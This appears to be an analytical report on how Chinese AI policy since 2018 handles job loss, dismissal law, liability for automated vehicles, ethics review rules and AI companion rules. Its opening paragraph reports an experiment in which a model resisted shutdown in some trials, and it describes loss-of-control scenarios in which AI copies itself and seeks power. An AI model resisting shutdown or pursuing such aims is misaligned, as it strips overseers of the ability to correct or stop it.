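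Loss of control had a heading in the 2021 guidelines, and Framework 1.0 describes it more dramatically, as AI that copies itself, acquires resources and tries to take power from humans. Zhang and colleagues point out that Framework 2.0 makes preventing it a principle of governance, and they connect this with a wider official interest in AI emergencies. The national emergency plan of February 2025, for example, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. CAICT's 2026 report adds laboratory evidence, including an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 trials. An emergency plan is poorly suited to a slow decline in the demand for drivers, which has no comparable moment of crisis.

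### Do binding rules mention job loss?

The most detailed comparison is *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, a 2024 study by researchers at American universities and AI safety companies. They went line by line through 24 policies, 16 of them written by companies and the other eight by Chinese, American and EU authorities, and sorted every risk named in them into 314 detailed types under 45 broader headings. Five Chinese documents, including the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, covered 23 of the 45 headings.

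The heading for displacing or disempowering workers was not one of the 23. No company policy in the study mentioned it. The researchers found it only in the American executive order on AI of October 2023, which warned against "harmful labor-force disruptions". That order offered weak protection because its requirements were largely voluntary, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

China's rules had a heading that the other two jurisdictions lacked, "disrupting social order", which covers content that subverts state authority or damages state interests. The heading has little connection to the changes in industry and work that TC260 describes in similar words.

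The mapping is limited evidence because it records only risks that a text names, one of the five Chinese documents is technical guidance, and the study leaves out general labour law, which applies to dismissals whatever their cause. The study also seems to have missed Article 20 of the rules on recommendation algorithms, which requires platforms that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest. That article would help a delivery rider whose app sets impossible deadlines, but not a taxi driver who has lost their job. The national standard for generative AI services of April 2025, which is recommended rather than compulsory, does not cover job loss either. Zhang and colleagues summarise its 31 risks as content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability of service.

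## What has happened in China to jobs, liability and social ethics since 2018?

China's AI rules barely cover job loss, so the evidence on it comes from labour economists, and workers replaced by software have to rely on general labour law. Accidents also fall mostly under older laws. But the national government issued two sets of rules on AI ethics in 2026.

### Which workers are most exposed?

The most precise estimate comes from a 2020 study of listed Chinese manufacturers, which Lu and Gui summarise. In it, Wang Yongqin and Dong Wen found that a company's demand for labour fell by 0.18% for every 1% increase in its industrial robots. The effect could add up. According to industry figures that Cai Fang cites, the number of robots at work in China grew by 17% a year from 2018 to 2023, to 1.76 million. But Cai also links the robots to a shortage of workers. The population aged 15 to 64 peaked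 in 2013, and average real wages rose by 128% between 2006 and 2021. As in the August 2018 employment study, some of the lost jobs may therefore have been ones that companies struggled to fill.

Researchers at Peking University and the recruitment company Zhaopin tracked demand for various occupations from 2018 to 2023. According to Lu and Gui, demand fell for translators, editors and programmers, whose work AI affects heavily, and rose for machine operators and machine-learning engineers. The researchers concluded that AI had replaced more work than it had complemented. The trend alone can't prove this, because companies may have hired fewer editors or programmers for other reasons. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, and the pandemic lasted for about half the period.

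Jia and Du (2024), in *人工智能对劳动力市场的影响*, compared occupations using the China Urban Labor Survey, a household survey. They too found that AI affects professional and technical staff most, with much less effect on manufacturing workers. Because the overall effect depends on a country's mix of jobs, speed of adoption and laws, they think AI is unlikely to change total employment in China much in the short term, compared with the United States. They also want better labour market monitoring and basic data.

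These findings weaken the case for the white paper's advice to cut university courses that lead to replaceable jobs. Programming would have looked like a safe choice in 2018, but demand for programmers, among others, later fell. In 2023 the education ministry and four other bodies set out to adjust about a fifth of university programmes by 2025, but they judged programmes by whether they suited economic and social needs, not by whether AI could do the work.

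None of the three studies shows how long displaced workers stay unemployed, so structural unemployment caused by AI remains unmeasured. Lu and Gui cite official figures that suggest a skills mismatch: China was short of five million AI specialists in 2023, while the unemployment rate among people aged 16 to 24 was 20.4% that April. But youth unemployment has many causes, and the figure does not separate out the effect of AI.

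### Will jobs be restructured or lost?

The industry ministry, which oversees CAICT, is optimistic about jobs. In 2026 its vice minister Zhang Yunming acknowledged that AI will cause employment problems, but argued that restructuring jobs does not mean eliminating them. He said the industrial and information revolutions had raised the same fears and eventually created new jobs, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. He also said China had more than 6,000 AI companies, though that is little indication of how many people they employ.

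Economists often analyse Zhang's argument with a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. It arranges tasks in order, from those that suit machines best to those that suit people best. Machines do the tasks up to a point *I*, and people do the rest, up to *N*. With total output *Y* and *L* workers, the wage is

*W* = (*Y*/*L*) × (*N* − *I*)

The last term is the share of tasks left to people. If output per worker is 100 and people do 60% of the tasks, the wage is 60. If automation cuts their share to 50%, output per worker must reach 120 to keep the wage at 60. New tasks raise *N* and restore the share. When new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, the wage rises because, under the model's assumptions, people have a bigger advantage over machines in the new tasks than in the old ones.

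Bai, Zhu and Luo (2026), in *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间*, reject this assumption for AI. They argue that a system that learns for itself may master a new task faster and more cheaply than a person can retrain. If people have no greater advantage in new tasks than in old ones, the gain in wages falls to zero, even when new tasks appear as fast as old ones are automated. The retraining that CAICT recommended in 2018 would also be less useful, because AI could soon do the new jobs too. However, this result follows from their own assumption about AI, and the article offers no new data. More usefully, it criticizes earlier research, much of which draws conclusions about AI from data on industrial robots.

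Bai and colleagues propose shortening legal working hours to spread the remaining work over more people. They accept that companies might pay existing staff overtime instead. The policy would create jobs only if overtime were expensive enough and hiring cheap enough.

Cai is also pessimistic about what the market will do by itself. In his July 2024 essay *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, he calls large-scale job losses almost inevitable. AI models cost so much to build and run that their owners must recover the money, and the obvious way is to help customers use less labour. He accepts that technology has created better jobs in the past, but points out that they usually didn't go to the people who had lost the old ones, and often went to a later generation. He therefore wants a stronger welfare state, longer free schooling and an end to the household registration rules that separate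 migrant workers from their children.

By 2025 he had also proposed that people, rather than AI, make the final decision on mass layoffs, that employers have a duty to retrain staff, and that the state track individual occupations. He also argues that as the state provides more of what households need, labour becomes cheaper for companies and they gain less by replacing it. This is the weakest step in his argument, because the state has to pay for those services, and taxing wages or business to do so could cancel the saving.

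Zhang and Cai could both be right about the total number of jobs in the long run. They differ more over whether the state should wait for the labour market to adjust or influence what companies build. Official policy has moved some way towards Cai's position. In September 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council called for an active response to AI's effects on employment. The State Council's "AI+" opinion of August 2025, whose main purpose is to spread AI through the economy, also calls for employment risk assessments, training, and directing innovation towards fields that could create many jobs. These policies instruct officials but do not give workers a right to keep their jobs.

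### Can a company dismiss someone because AI does the work?

Courts have offered workers some protection. A court in Hangzhou ruled that a company had unlawfully dismissed a worker after automating the job, the Russian technology site iXBT.com reported in August 2026. Pak (2026) found in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* that workers were still worried because the economy was sluggish and China's leaders were pressing for AI adoption.

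The disputes concern Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law. It allows an employer to dismiss someone, with notice and severance pay, if the "objective circumstances" behind the contract have changed so much that it cannot be carried out, and the two sides fail to agree on new terms. In a case published by Beijing's labour authority in December 2025, arbitrators in the city ruled that a company had unlawfully dismissed a man who had collected map data by hand. They found that the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive, and that this business decision was not a change in objective circumstances.

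Workers who are unlawfully dismissed normally receive money, although they can also ask for their jobs back. Lawful severance is one month's pay for each year of service, and unlawful dismissal doubles it. Someone who earned 10,000 yuan a month for ten years would get 200,000 yuan instead of 100,000. If the software costs little to run, the company recovers the extra 100,000 yuan from ten months of saved wages. The rulings therefore make replacing workers with software more expensive and give companies a reason to offer them another post, but they don't prevent replacement.

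They also leave large gaps. Article 41 of the same law allows mass layoffs because of major technological innovation if the company first tries changing contracts, consults staff and reports its plan to the labour authorities. A company can also leave vacancies unfilled. About 200 million people in China were in flexible work in 2023, according to Lu and Gui, and many have no employment contract to enforce. A judgment from Hangzhou also does not bind courts elsewhere. 東洋経済オンライン's *AI大国を目指す中国が｢AIリストラ｣を許さない理由* (2026), a Japanese version of a New York Times article, presents the ruling as a sign of the government's will. Existing labour law is enough to explain the ruling, though a government worried about unemployment has good reason to publicise it.

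### Who pays when an automated vehicle injures someone?

Suppose a driverless taxi in Shenzhen hits a pedestrian who did nothing wrong and is left with a permanent disability, and the compensation comes to one million yuan. Chinese law settles the bill in this order:

1. The taxi's compulsory insurance pays first. Its limit for death or disability is 180,000 yuan when the vehicle's side is responsible.
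2. Any commercial insurance pays next, under Article 1213 of the Civil Code. If the policy covers 500,000 yuan, 320,000 yuan remains.
3. The vehicle's side owes the remainder, under Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law. A pedestrian's own fault would reduce the amount. If the vehicle's side were not at fault at all, it would owe no more than 10%.
4. Shenzhen's 2022 regulations on intelligent vehicles specify who represents the vehicle's side. If the vehicle has a driver, the driver pays, even if the system was in control. If a fully automated vehicle has no driver, its owner or manager pays, which here means the taxi company.
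5. If a defect caused the crash, the taxi company can recover its money from the manufacturer or seller. The pedestrian can also sue either of them directly under Article 1203 of the Civil Code.

Most of these rules existed in some form before CAICT asked for legislation in 2018. Shenzhen's main addition was the fourth step, which gives the victim a clear person or company to claim from while the businesses involved argue about the cause. The arrangement is harder on private owners, because a driver may have to pay first for a software error and then sue the carmaker.

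A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was careful, but somebody has to prove the defect. The Product Quality Law also excuses a manufacturer if the science available when the product went on sale could not have revealed the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for driving software, whose makers cannot test every situation on the road. Updates complicate matters further, because the software running at the time of a crash may differ from the version the customer bought.

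National rules on automated vehicles have developed through trials similar to the supervised ones that CAICT recommended. In November 2023 four ministries set up a pilot programme on public roads. The organisation using the vehicle pays for the vehicle's share of the damage and can then claim from a manufacturer, software developer or other party at fault. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two models with conditional automation, in which the car drives itself in set conditions but a person must take over on request. One model could drive itself in traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and the other on certain roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h.

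A crash in Anhui province shows that the rules leave gaps. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway, and three people died. Data published by Xiaomi showed that the car had been travelling at 116 km/h with its driver-assistance system on, in a lane that was closed ahead for roadworks. The system detected an obstacle, gave a warning and began to slow the car, and the driver took control about a second later. The car struck the barrier at about 97 km/h, two to four seconds after the warning.

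Because the system only assisted the driver, the law treated the driver as responsible throughout. That responsibility does not settle whether such a late warning was a defect, or whether the carmaker had led drivers to trust the system too much. The manufacturer also held the most important evidence, which a victim's family would need for a product liability claim. In April 2025 the industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what such systems could do.

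Crashes like this one prove that automated cars can cause harm, but not that they are more dangerous than human drivers. Comparing the two would require injury rates per kilometre on similar roads. China has largely met CAICT's call for testing and trials, but only partly met its call for legislation. Phoebe Zhang's *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws* reported in June 2026 that the State Council was still working on comprehensive legislation.

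### What do the new ethics rules cover?

In 2018 CAICT wanted universities, research institutes and companies to set up bodies to study AI ethics. The government has since turned this idea into a system of ethics reviews. Ten departments drafted the rules in August 2025 and issued them on 20 March 2026. The industry ministry announced them on 3 April. The rules apply to research and development that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development.

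Under the final text of the measures, an organisation doing such work must have an ethics committee with experts in technology, applications, ethics and law. A project leader submits the plan, the data sources, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. In most cases, it must then check approved projects at least once a year, and it can suspend or stop them. An organisation without a suitable committee can use an outside service centre. Projects on a government list of riskier work need a second review by outside experts.

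The committee considers human welfare, fairness, control, transparency, accountability and privacy. Fairness includes preventing discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation", a term for software that drives workers too hard. Accountability requires records that allow investigators to trace what a system did. Job loss is not on the list, though a committee could raise it under human welfare. It is not required to ask how many people a system would replace.

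The company that wants to launch a product appoints and funds the committee that reviews it, so Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* overstates the committee's independence when it compares the continuing checks to the regulation of medicines. Companies can avoid the second, outside review if their project already needs a registration or licence that takes ethics into account. The measures refer to existing laws on data, cybersecurity and scientific research for penalties. The measures are still stronger than the voluntary codes that Wang Yanyu criticised in 2020, because a committee can stop a project, though it is unknown how often committees will do so. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that the ministry was only starting to try out the system, in provinces that host national AI pilot zones.

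The second set of rules covers AI companions, which are chatbots that imitate a human personality and offer users a continuing emotional relationship. The Cyberspace Administration and four other departments issued the rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists content requirements, safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and elderly users. The December 2025 draft covered emotional interaction in general, but the final version applies only to continuous interaction, according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. An ordinary customer-service bot with a friendly tone should therefore fall outside the rules.

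These rules address emotional dependence, a harm CAICT did not name in its 2018 definition or recommendations. The evidence of such dependence in China is weak. CAICT's January 2026 report illustrates the danger with an American lawsuit in which parents blamed ChatGPT for the suicide of their 16-year-old son, but a lawsuit cannot show how common dependence is among Chinese users. As evidence of damage to public trust in China, CAICT reports that the news platform Toutiao blocked more than 930,000 low-quality AI-generated items in 2024. That figure measures the platform's moderation and is little evidence of whether people trust each other less. The state has adopted much of the proposed remedy, but the serious effect on ethics and morality that CAICT warned of therefore remains unmeasured.

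Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the companion rules define key terms poorly, leave the position of some providers unclear and rely on too simple a test of who is vulnerable. They want regulators to consider users' mental condition as well, since a depressed 30-year-old may need more protection than a healthy pensioner. They also propose a risk test before launch and different duties for companies that deal with users directly and those that supply the underlying technology.

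The government has a conflicting interest because it also wants the industry to grow. Dong and Wang note that the 2017 AI plan called for assistants capable of emotional interaction, and that the "AI+" opinion of 2025 encourages faster development of companion applications. A company that follows this policy will try to make a chatbot that people enjoy spending time with, and regulators will then have to decide when users have become too attached to it.
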